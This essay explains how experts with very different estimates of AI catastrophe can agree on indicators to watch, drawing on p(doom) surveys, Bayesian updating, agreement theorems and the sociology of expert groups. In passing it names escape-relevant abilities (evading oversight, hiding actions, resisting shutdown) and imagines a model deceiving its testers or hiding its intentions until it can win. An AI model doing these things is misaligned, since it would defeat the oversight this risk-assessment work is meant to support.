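# How Experts Who Disagree About Catastrophic Risk Agree on What to Watch

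## Sharing an indicator without sharing a probability

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill a large part of humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts are the standard examples, and many researchers now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that in May 2023 many of the best-known figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such events have few or no precedents, so experts cannot simply count past cases, and their probability estimates differ widely. For AI, Field notes, prominent researchers' estimates range from effectively zero to 99%. Yet researchers with different estimates sign the same warnings and agree on what to measure.

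### Estimate, indicator, threshold, common concern

Suppose one hydrologist puts the probability of a ruinous flood in a river town this century at 2%, and another puts it at 40%. These are estimates, the probabilities or dates that people give for an outcome. Both hydrologists read the same river gauge. The water level is an indicator, something observable that people agree to track because it bears on the risk. If the town decides to evacuate when the water reaches five metres, that level is a threshold, a value of an indicator at which a stated response is due. The hydrologists may also agree that the town should do something about floods. This is a common concern, the shared judgement that a risk deserves action, whatever probability each person gives it.

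Experts can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. The hydrologists can use the same gauge and still disagree about whether to evacuate at five metres or six. Even if they had both put the probability at 10%, they could disagree about whether that justifies the cost of a levee.

The AI debate has its own cases. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes one in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research to work on AI safety, founded an institute for it and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted although he was less worried than Tsimerman. He did not know how worried he ought to be, and with stakes this high he wanted more people to think about it. He also gives a sum. If mathematicians lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the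 expected number of lives saved is over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. The starting probability does not enter into this, provided it is at least 0.1%, so a person at 1% and a person at 90% get the same eight million. (The 0.1 is itself a guess, and people can disagree about that too.)

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should give no weight to anyone's probability of extinction from AI. But they think well of quantitative forecasts in general. Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that collects experts' forecasts about AI, and he considers that work extremely valuable.

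People can also hold similar estimates and act in opposite ways. *Cutting AI safety down to size*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the threshold for seeking a pause in AI development at about a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe, and treats differences between estimates above that as generally irrelevant to action. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) notes that industry leaders such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25%. Their companies are still building AI. Someone with an estimate of 15% could campaign for a pause or run an AI company, depending on how they judge a pause's benefits and drawbacks, which the estimate doesn't measure.

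Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about ten of them occur. Nobody can run this check on human extinction, which happens at most once and would leave no one to compare the forecasts with the outcome. Updating means changing an estimate in response to evidence. A crux is a question whose answer would change the estimates of people who disagree. Whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI system is a plausible crux. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% would probably raise that estimate on learning that people could not, and someone at 90% would probably lower theirs on learning that people could.

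### The probabilities people have stated

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is usually called "p(doom)". Several writers compiled such estimates in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had set off public alarm. The figures below come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and from Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

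| Person | Stated probability | Outcome and period, as reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", no period | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | over 95% | "doom", no period | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | "doom", no period | Shendruk |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | 10–30% | "doom", no period | Shendruk |
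| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome, no period | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction, no period | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within the next decade | Axios |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | above 0% | "doom", no period | Shendruk |
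| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no figure | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

The highest estimate in this range is close to certainty. The lowest has no exact number because LeCun gives comparisons, which compilers interpret differently. The campaign group PauseAI lists him with the note that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid, while Growiec and Prettner record a confident 0%. Such lists also leave out anyone who declines to name a figure, and people who think the exercise is misguided are the most likely to do so. The table therefore shows how far apart the stated numbers are, but it is a poor guide to what the typical expert thinks.

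In a CBS interview reported by Nolan in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton said the probability that AI systems take control from people is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. Yampolskiy's figure is above that range, and LeCun's comparisons seem to put him below it. The range is still a fair description of a common concern, because it includes most of the people in the table and anyone within it has reason to take the risk seriously.

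### Why the figures are not like for like

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios explains that some people mean the death of every human being, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. One person's estimate can change considerably with the definition. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026, gave several estimates in 2023. He put the chance of a takeover by AI systems at 22%, and the chance of most humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI at 20%. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly spoiled its future in some way within those ten years. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 paper, lists 46% as his estimate for extinction.

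Surveys have the same problem. The question in the largest survey of AI researchers, in 2023, was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so respondents could count a future in which nobody dies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In another study, cited by PauseAI, domain experts gave 3% for an existential catastrophe from AI and 12% for an AI catastrophe, so the same people's estimates differed by a factor of four depending on the definition.

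The periods also differ, and most figures in the table have no stated period. Even a stated period can change when others repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A week later, Shendruk changed this to "by 2030". The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", although the article itself gives the correct period.

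Estimates of p(doom) can also differ because they assume different conditions. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things the term can mean. Some are plain forecasts, such as death by AI within five to ten years or within 80 to 200. Others assume that someone has already built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible could give a tiny probability to the plain forecast and a large one to the conditional version. King adds that each version has its own cruxes, so two people may argue at length about a difference that comes from answering different questions.

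One condition matters especially for policy, namely what society does in the meantime. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries an objection to single p(doom) figures on this ground. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* the complaint is that one number hides the difference between thinking the world cannot prevent catastrophe and thinking that it can but won't. A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose one person puts catastrophe at 91% whatever anyone does. Another thinks it certain without an effective response and 10% likely with one, and gives such a response one chance in ten. The second person's total is

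0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 10% = 91%.

Both report 91%, but the first thinks no policy is worth the trouble, while the second thinks the right policy would remove 90 percentage points of risk. Christiano's estimates partly follow this pattern. He gave a 15% probability to a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and about 50% to the same event if nobody tried to avoid it.

It is also unclear whose opinion an estimate reflects. Hinton appears at 10 to 20% in the table but at about 50% in Growiec and Prettner's account. In 2024 he said that his own view was above 50%, and that he gave 10 to 20% because other people he knew thought the risk was lower. Averaging that lower figure with those people's estimates would therefore count their views twice.

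Finally, even the people who hold these probabilities describe them as rough. Axios reports that Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates them is "just making a wild guess". Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% on another without any new evidence. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar past cases, by deduction from a trusted model, or by subjective judgement. Insurers can use induction for car accidents, and astronomers can use some induction and some deduction for asteroids. For extinction by AI there are no similar cases and no theory, so only judgement remains, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a state may impose burdens on people on that basis. This seems right about how much authority the numbers have, but it does not show that the risk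 is small, because the lack of a method undermines LeCun's near-zero estimate as much as Yampolskiy's near-certainty.

Much of the spread seems to remain even when everyone answers the same question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, all participants gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and Shendruk reports that the answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%.

### What people can watch instead

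Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that many expert forecasts were too vague to check. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then wait. Waiting is not much use for forecasts of human extinction. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters give probabilities for AI-caused losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford suggests that these might tell us something about the larger ones. Whether they do is itself a crux, because someone who expects a capable system to hide its intentions until it can win would not be much reassured by a decade without such losses.

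Other possible indicators are the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. According to Axios, it would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. People can test for most of these abilities. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% can accept this list, and so can someone who puts it at 1% because they expect the abilities to arrive late or engineers to contain them.

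The indicators a person wants to watch depend mostly on how they expect a catastrophe to happen, and little on how likely they think it is. *Taboo p(doom)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines two people with the same p(doom). One expects machines to kill everyone for raw materials, and the other expects a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and life may even be pleasant. The essay argues that these futures probably call for different interventions. They would also call for different indicators, since a test of whether a model resists shutdown does little to track how people gradually hand over decisions to well-behaved machines.

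How can people who disagree so widely about the probability of catastrophe agree on what to watch? And does that agreement leave them free to revise their estimates? Someone who has spent two years telling the public that a risk is urgent has staked their reputation on it, and may find it hard to come down from 40% to 4% when the indicators stay flat. It may be just as hard for someone who has spent those years calling the risk hype to raise their estimate.

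The evidence is of several kinds, each with limits. Formal theory can prove that a pattern of agreement is possible or impossible under stated assumptions, but not that real experts meet those assumptions. Historical records show what groups of scientists did and what came of it, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. An experiment can bring opponents together, give them the same material and record who changes their view. Surveys can record agreement and disagreement in the same group. In Field's sample of 111 AI experts, 78% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, though only about one in ten of the people invited had replied. A joint document preserves the exact words its signatories could accept, but seldom their reasons. Evidence from observed practice is the hardest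 to get, because an indicator has to move after someone has said what they would do if it did.

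## Probability theory: when the same evidence moves people together

Suppose person A puts the probability of some danger at 30% and person B puts it at 1%. They agree on an indicator to watch, and they agree that it will appear with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2, as a false alarm, if it is not. For AI, the indicator might be a system passing a test of its ability to evade oversight, but the arithmetic is the same for floods or asteroids.

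### From one signal to five

Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which means the indicator is four times as probable if one hypothesis is true as if its rival is. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, a person multiplies their earlier odds by the likelihood ratio to get their new odds. A's 30% means odds of 30 to 70. When the indicator appears, these become 120 to 70, a probability of about 63%. B's odds were 1 to 99 and become 4 to 99, or about 3.9%.

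A and B applied the same rule to the same evidence, and the gap between their probabilities grew from 29 percentage points to 59. Someone who watched only the gap would think the evidence had driven them apart. The table shows what happens if more signals of the same strength appear.

| Signals that have appeared | A | B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 29 |
| 1 | 63% | 3.9% | 59 |
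| 2 | 87% | 14% | 73 |
| 3 | 96% | 39% | 57 |
| 4 | 99% | 72% | 27 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 91% | 9 |

In every row, A's odds are about 42 times B's. The gap between their probabilities eventually closes because a probability cannot pass 100%, and A gets close to that limit first. Good news closes the gap faster. If the first indicator fails to appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or a quarter, so A drops to 9.7% and B to 0.25%, which immediately shrinks the gap to 9 points.

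The table assumes that the signals are independent: once we know whether the danger is real, seeing one signal doesn't help us predict the others. Real indicators often aren't independent. Four tests of AI systems may all come up positive because the same developer trained one larger model. If four signals always appear together, they count as one, and B's estimate should rise only to 3.9%, not to 72%.

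### Agreeing to watch without agreeing on the meaning

Now suppose B thinks the indicator is equally likely to appear whether or not the danger is real. B's likelihood ratio is 1, so B stays at 1% however many signals appear, while A climbs to 99%. This can happen even if they chose the indicator together and agree about when it has appeared, because they disagree about what it means.

Partial doubt about the tests also matters a great deal. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that all four tests work as A believes, and an even chance that all four are junk and come up positive half the time whether or not there is danger. Four positive results then raise B's probability of danger to only about 7%, instead of 72%. Four positives have a probability of 1 in 16 if the tests are junk, but only 1 in 625 if the tests work and there is no danger, so B ends up about 92% sure that the tests are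 junk. To A this may look like an excuse B invented after losing the argument, but B's reasoning is sound given where B started. A and B would do better to argue about the quality of the tests before the results come in.

A likelihood ratio can also be close to 1 when both people understand the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new kind of weapon the West sends has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a tactical nuclear weapon, while on a rival theory the chance is zero. If someone starts with even odds on the two theories and the West sends three new kinds of weapon with no nuclear response, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%, because a nuclear response was unlikely under that theory too. Similarly, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence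 against the view that AI has a small chance of causing one in any given year, but much stronger evidence against the view that one would have happened by now.

### Revisions a person can already foresee

Before anyone checks the indicator, A can work out what each result would do. A thinks it will appear with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. In that case A will go to 63.2%, and otherwise to 9.7%. The average of these two future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is

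0.38 × 63.2% + 0.62 × 9.7% = 30%,

which is A's estimate today. For B the indicator has a 20.6% chance of appearing, and the same sum comes to 1%.

Anyone who updates by Bayes' rule must have an estimate today that equals the average estimate they expect to have tomorrow. If A expected to be at 45% on average next year, A would already have the reasons for 45% and should say 45% now.

The philosopher Carlsmith (2023) applied the rule to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, and began by explaining that a good Bayesian can often predict the direction of their next revision, which people sometimes think is impossible. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect with 99% probability to become surer. Their expected confidence after reading it is still 99%, because there is a 1% chance that it falls to zero. In the same way, A has a 62%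 chance of becoming less worried when the indicator comes due, and B has a 79% chance.

The rule limits how far a person can expect to move. Carlsmith points out that people should give their estimate at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. B, at 1%, should therefore see at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%, because a higher chance would be enough to push the average of B's possible future estimates above 1%. The same limit applies to very high estimates. Someone at 99.99%, the figure Axios gives for Yampolskiy, should see at most a 1% chance of ever coming down to 99%.

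Carlsmith had broken the rule himself in a report on AI risk, where he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures implied that if such systems arrived, he would feel about 92% sure that things would be fine. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he decided the 5% was too low.

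He also shows how such a mistake could cost money. Suppose someone in 2023 thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". They put the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. They agree that if the model is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in case of doom. This seems a good deal, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 at that point. But when the model arrives and is scary smart, they get scared and raise their estimate of doom to 50%. They must then sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50. If they had foreseen that reaction and trusted it, their overall estimate in 2023 would have been 42%.

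Whether to trust a later estimate is a matter of judgement. A person with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they board, but this gives them no reason to raise it beforehand. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, while others may expect to get carried away. The rule applies only to people who expect their later estimates to be reasonable responses to evidence.

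Some people can reasonably expect their worry to grow. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, a traveller on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, they will see an all-clear sign after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their probability of dying is now 8%, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% in a mile, when no sign appears. Someone who expects powerful AI, and thinks it will probably turn out to be safe, may be in this position. Their worry would rise as the technology came closer and fall once it had proved harmless. But the traveller can foresee a rise of only two percentage points. If their estimate is 50% after a mile with no sign, either something surprised them or the 8% was wrong.

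The rule also gives a test of whether a campaigner is still open to evidence. Suppose a campaigner at 40% would go higher if the indicators rose but would not come down if they stayed flat. The average of the campaigner's possible future estimates is then above 40%, so 40% cannot be their real estimate. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone worried about AI say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort. A sceptic who plans to dismiss every alarming result and count every reassuring one makes the same error in reverse. Either of them could find the mistake before any results arrive by writing down what their estimate would be after each possible result.

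### When the probability is high enough to act

Suppose a precaution costs £20 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion if the danger is real. Its expected benefit is the probability of the danger times £1 billion, so it is worth buying when that probability is above 2% (£20 million divided by £1 billion). In general, a precaution is worth buying when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost divided by the loss averted. Weather forecasters use this cost-loss rule for decisions such as whether to grit the roads.

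If the precaution cost only £5 million, the cut-off would be 0.5%, so A, at 30%, and B, at 1%, would both want it immediately. This is how people with very different estimates can sign the same call for cheap measures. A's support is firmer, though. If the indicator fails to appear, B's estimate falls to 0.25% and B should stop supporting the precaution, while A's falls to 9.7% and A should continue.

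At £20 million, only A wants to act now. B should join if the indicator appears, since 3.9% is above the 2% cut-off. They can therefore consider a conditional commitment, a promise to buy the precaution only if the indicator appears. The table shows the expected gain from each policy by each person's own estimate.

| Policy | Expected gain by A's estimate | Expected gain by B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
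| Act now | £280 million | −£10 million |
| Act only if the indicator appears | £232 million | £4 million |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

Both A and B prefer the conditional commitment to doing nothing. B considers it the best policy because it spends the money mostly in cases where the danger has become more likely. A would rather act now, and estimates that waiting costs £48 million, mainly because the indicator fails to appear in a fifth of the cases where the danger is real. But if A cannot act without B, the commitment is much better for A than continued argument. Neither has to persuade the other about the probability. Some AI companies have put similar commitments into their safety policies.

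The bargain works only if the precaution is still effective after the indicator appears. If the first clear sign of danger comes too late, the policy in the middle row of the table is worthless. A and B must also have similar views of the cost and the loss, which people in the AI debate often do not. Finally, B must believe that the indicator is evidence of danger. If B thinks it is equally likely to appear whether or not the danger is real, B is promising to spend £20 million in response to a random event, and the policy has a negative value for B.

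At a cut-off of 2%, A would want the precaution even if the indicator failed to appear, so the "only if" in the promise is a concession by A. With one indicator, there is no cut-off at which both would, by their own estimates, act if it appears and not otherwise, because A would need the cut-off to be above 9.7% and B would need it to be below 3.9%. Two independent indicators make such a cut-off possible. If neither appears, A falls to 2.6%, and if both appear, B rises to 14%, so at a cut-off of 5% they would agree on what to do in either case. If only one appears, the two results cancel out, and A and B are back at 30% and 1%. The further apart people's initial estimates are, the stronger the evidence they need before the same result can decide the matter for both.

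### Whether rational people can agree to disagree

So far A and B have learned only from the indicator, but they could also learn from each other. B might wonder what A knows that would justify 30%, and A might wonder the same about B's 1%. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that, under certain conditions, this process cannot stop while they still disagree.

If two people have the same prior (the probability they held before either received any private information) and their present estimates are common knowledge, then those estimates are equal, even if they reached them from quite different information. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

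Aumann thought the proof was almost too easy to publish. It starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between A and B. A's private information divides these situations into groups, and A knows which group contains the true one. If A's estimate of an event's probability is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, since otherwise B could not be sure of it. A's estimate is therefore also the event's probability across all the situations. The same reasoning applies to B. Because A and B share a prior, the event has only one probability across all the situations, so their estimates must match.

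His illustration is a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same prior, on which every bias is equally likely, and each sees one toss in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if each may have seen several tosses and neither knows how many the other saw. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail would also estimate 2/3, so the other person can't tell from the estimate alone how much evidence it is based on. Both should still revise their estimates, and if they keep exchanging new ones, they will eventually agree.

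*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that if two people share a prior and each has only finitely many possible pieces of private information, they will reach agreement just by taking turns stating and revising their estimates. Their progress may not be visible. For any number of rounds, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last round and then agree. Each repetition is still informative, because it rules out some situations in which the speaker would have given a different estimate.

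They may still agree without using everything they know. Suppose two people each see a different one of two flipped fair coins and estimate the probability that the coins match. Each says 50%, as the other expected, so neither learns anything and they agree at once. If they had told each other what they saw, they would know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in a precise mathematical sense, and that exchanging estimates normally leads to the same result as pooling the evidence. But real experts seldom know enough about how their colleagues think to reconstruct the evidence from a percentage, so they would be wise to exchange their reasons as well.

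Forty years later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite sequence of stated opinions could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation. Two people could agree on 1/4 for several rounds and then jump together to 3/4. An expert could repeat one number while a student changes their estimate in any direction before agreeing. The only exception is that if one person states 0% or 100%, the other must agree immediately, because in the model this amounts to claiming a proof. So if two AI researchers have repeated 30% and 1% for years, for example, an outsider cannot tell from the numbers alone that either is being unreasonable.

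### The case against common priors

The p(doom) figures of well-known researchers are public, and the researchers know each other's views, but they still disagree. If Aumann's theorem is right, at least one of its conditions must not hold for them.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On this view, rational people share a prior and assign different probabilities only when they have different information. Aumann recognised that his own theorem could count against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other often disagree strongly about probabilities. He thought this evidence inconclusive because a person may respect a colleague's intelligence and still suspect them of a systematic bias, such as a tendency to ignore unpleasant information. For example, B may think that science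 fiction has influenced A too much, while A may think that B avoids considering the risk because it is distressing.

There are other reasons to doubt that people share a prior. A common prior is the opinion two people would have held before they had any information, and nobody has ever been in that state. One can argue about what that opinion should be for a coin, but there is no obvious place to start for the chance that a machine more capable than any person would turn against people. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart find that requiring people to match their probabilities to known objective chances usually fixes only small parts of their opinions. The requirement doesn't help with extinction caused by AI, because no objective chance of it is known.

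Aumann's paper also comments on the Delphi method, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. He thought reconciling people's probabilities in this way makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their differences are innate. A and B can learn something about which case they are in by explaining their reasons to each other at length. If they move towards each other, part of the difference was information. If they are still at 30% and 1% after a week, the difference probably lies in their priors or in how far they trust each other's judgement, and more discussion of the same kind is unlikely to help.

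### Different starting points and a shared stream of data

People with different priors may still come to agree if they keep watching the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if neither of two such people rules out anything the other considers possible, each should be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will become arbitrarily close as the data accumulate. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with worked simulations, contrasts this with Aumann's result, in which two people have the same prior but different private information. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as agreement among rational and "not too opinionated" people, given enough common data.

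In the simulation a sceptic starts by giving a coin an 11% chance of landing heads, and an optimist starts at 89%. The true chance is 65%. After 600 tosses their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But convergence on everything else is slower. The lecture also tracks the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any future event whatever, and this has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. They agree almost exactly about the next toss and can still disagree by 23 points about some statement concerning the long run. (Strictly, as QuantEcon notes, a different theorem guarantees convergence for a coin with a fixed bias.)

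A and B meet the condition of the theorem. If the danger is real and they check ten independent indicators, they should expect about eight to appear, which would put A above 99.9% and B at almost 98%. If the danger is not real, they should expect about two, and both end up near zero. Even someone who starts at one in a million would reach about 51% after ten signals with a likelihood ratio of 4 and none against. No evidence can move someone who starts at exactly zero, so the confident 0% that Growiec and Prettner record for LeCun would never change if he meant it literally.

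Nielsen and Stewart doubt that the condition is as important as Bayesians think. It has little to do with how far apart people seem to be. People at 1% and 99% can satisfy it, while people at zero and one in a million do not. They also argue that rationality does not require it, because with infinitely many possibilities everybody has to give some of them probability zero, and people may choose different ones. Their proof covers two people who satisfy the condition only in part and share evidence that would eventually settle every question. Each must give probability 1 to the two of them either coming to agree completely or ending up as far apart as possible.

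*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) gives a version that does not depend on the forecasters' own beliefs. Two forecasters repeatedly give probabilities for all future outcomes, and either the outcomes discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge. This is appealing for a public dispute, where an audience wants to know whom to stop listening to. But the result requires a long series of outcomes, and for catastrophic risks only the indicators can supply one. Its usefulness therefore again depends on whether the forecasters agree about how the indicators relate to the catastrophe.

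### When the same data drive people apart

In the opening example, the gap widened while both people's estimates moved in the same direction. Polarisation is a stronger effect, in which the lower estimate falls and the higher one rises. Nielsen and Stewart proved that shared evidence polarises two Bayesians exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower estimate and above 1 for the person with the higher estimate. The first person then takes the evidence as a sign that the claim is false, while the second takes it as a sign that the claim is true.

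In their example, two experts put the chance that one party wins an election at 42% and 58%. Then they learn who has won each party's primary. The expert at 42% considers that party's nominee the weakest candidate in the race and drops to 33%. The expert at 58% considers the same nominee the strongest and rises to 67%. Neither has made a mistake. They already disagreed about the nominee, and the primary result made that disagreement affect their forecasts.

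The same evidence can even make people disagree about a question on which they fully agreed. In another of their examples, one person thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true and another thinks it is 90% likely. They are asked whether a fair coin toss will "match" the claim, meaning that the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or it lands tails and the claim is false. Both put the chance of a match at 50%. The coin then lands heads, so there is a match only if the claim is true, and one person now puts the chance at 10% and the other at 90%.

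It is easy to imagine a case like this in AI. Testers catch a model hiding its actions from them. A takes this as a sign of danger, because it shows that models deceive people. B takes it as a sign of safety, because it shows that testers can catch them. If A's likelihood ratio is 4 and B's is a quarter, A goes from 30% to 63% and B from 1% to 0.25%. They might both have put "a model caught deceiving its testers" at the top of their lists of things to watch. (Participants in one workshop of AI experts concluded that new data might not settle their disputes, which is what one would expect if they differ in this way.)

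Psychologists knew of this behaviour long before anyone had a Bayesian account of it. Nielsen and Stewart cite a 1979 experiment in which Lord and colleagues gave the same conflicting studies to people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime, and both sides became more confident. In 1982 the psychologists Ross and Anderson said that no sound rule for handling evidence could produce such a result. The theorem proves them wrong, and Jern and colleagues have since explained some of the experiments in Bayesian terms. The people in the experiments may still have been reasoning badly. Someone who becomes more confident after every study may have unusual likelihood ratios, or may be choosing whichever reading suits them. To tell which, one would have to ask them, before they saw the studies, what results they expected if they were right and what they expected if they were wrong.

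## Sociology and philosophy: how a group comes to speak with one voice

Person A, whose estimate is 30%, and person B, whose estimate is 1%, formed their views separately and then compared them. But governments usually hear from groups of experts, such as the UN's climate panel or the signatories of a warning about AI, and each group publishes a single text. If A and B are in the same group, someone has to find wording that both will endorse, and how they do so affects how much readers can learn from the text.

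### Epistemic communities

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a group of experts on whom governments come to rely. In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems they work on, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

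In the process Haas describes, a government faces a technical problem and is uncertain where its own interests lie, so it asks specialists what matters and which policies might work. As officials come to depend on this advice, they hand over responsibility, and the specialists gain a lasting position inside ministries and international secretariats. The resulting cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible. In one of Haas's cases, governments had to respond to a hypothesised threat to the ozone layer, an invisible layer of gas seven to fifteen miles up. Experts framed the issue before the negotiations and proposed specific policies.

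According to Haas, governments need such experts to explain how a physical or social process works and what would probably follow from a given action, not to guess the probability of discrete events. A and B could write that explanation together and still disagree about the probability of disaster, provided they agree about the causes. This would be impossible if B thought the indicator had nothing to do with the danger.

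It is unclear how much agreement such a community needs. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control formed several factions, which had common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. So a group can influence policy while its members disagree, although having common opponents probably helps.

The whole approach calls for caution. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and relied on single case studies. We cannot learn from a study of one influential group how often governments ignore equally united ones. Haas himself accepts that international power limits what experts can achieve. He also warns that shared beliefs can have serious unintended consequences, citing research on the "cult of the offensive",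 the conviction among European military planners before 1914 that the attacker would have the advantage.

### Sharing an object or a practice

Some groups cooperate with much less in common. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how the environment drives evolution. Its patron wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife, and the trappers who brought in animals wanted money. They all worked with the same specimens and forms. The amateur collectors' maps of California showed roads and campsites and the zoologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state.

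Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. Each group can use them in its own way, but they are stable enough for everyone to recognise them as the same thing. Grinnell achieved this by standardising how people collected specimens. A trapper could contribute by keeping the skull intact and writing down the date and place, whatever he thought about evolution.

An indicator can be a boundary object too. One person may read a rising score on a test of AI systems as progress and another as a warning, but both want the test to be accurate. Agreeing on a threshold is harder because everyone must agree to do the same thing when the indicator reaches it, which the museum never required of its trappers and zoologists.

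*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Judges often agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow ground for it, while leaving their larger theories out of the judgment. People can likewise agree to protect endangered species even though some think we owe it to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought this silence about reasons was useful, partly because the losing side gives up less when the law doesn't adopt the winning side's philosophy. The drawback is that such an agreement gives little guidance in a new case. If a rare beetle turns out to have no ecological or medical value, only the people who think we owe it to nature still have a reason to protect it.

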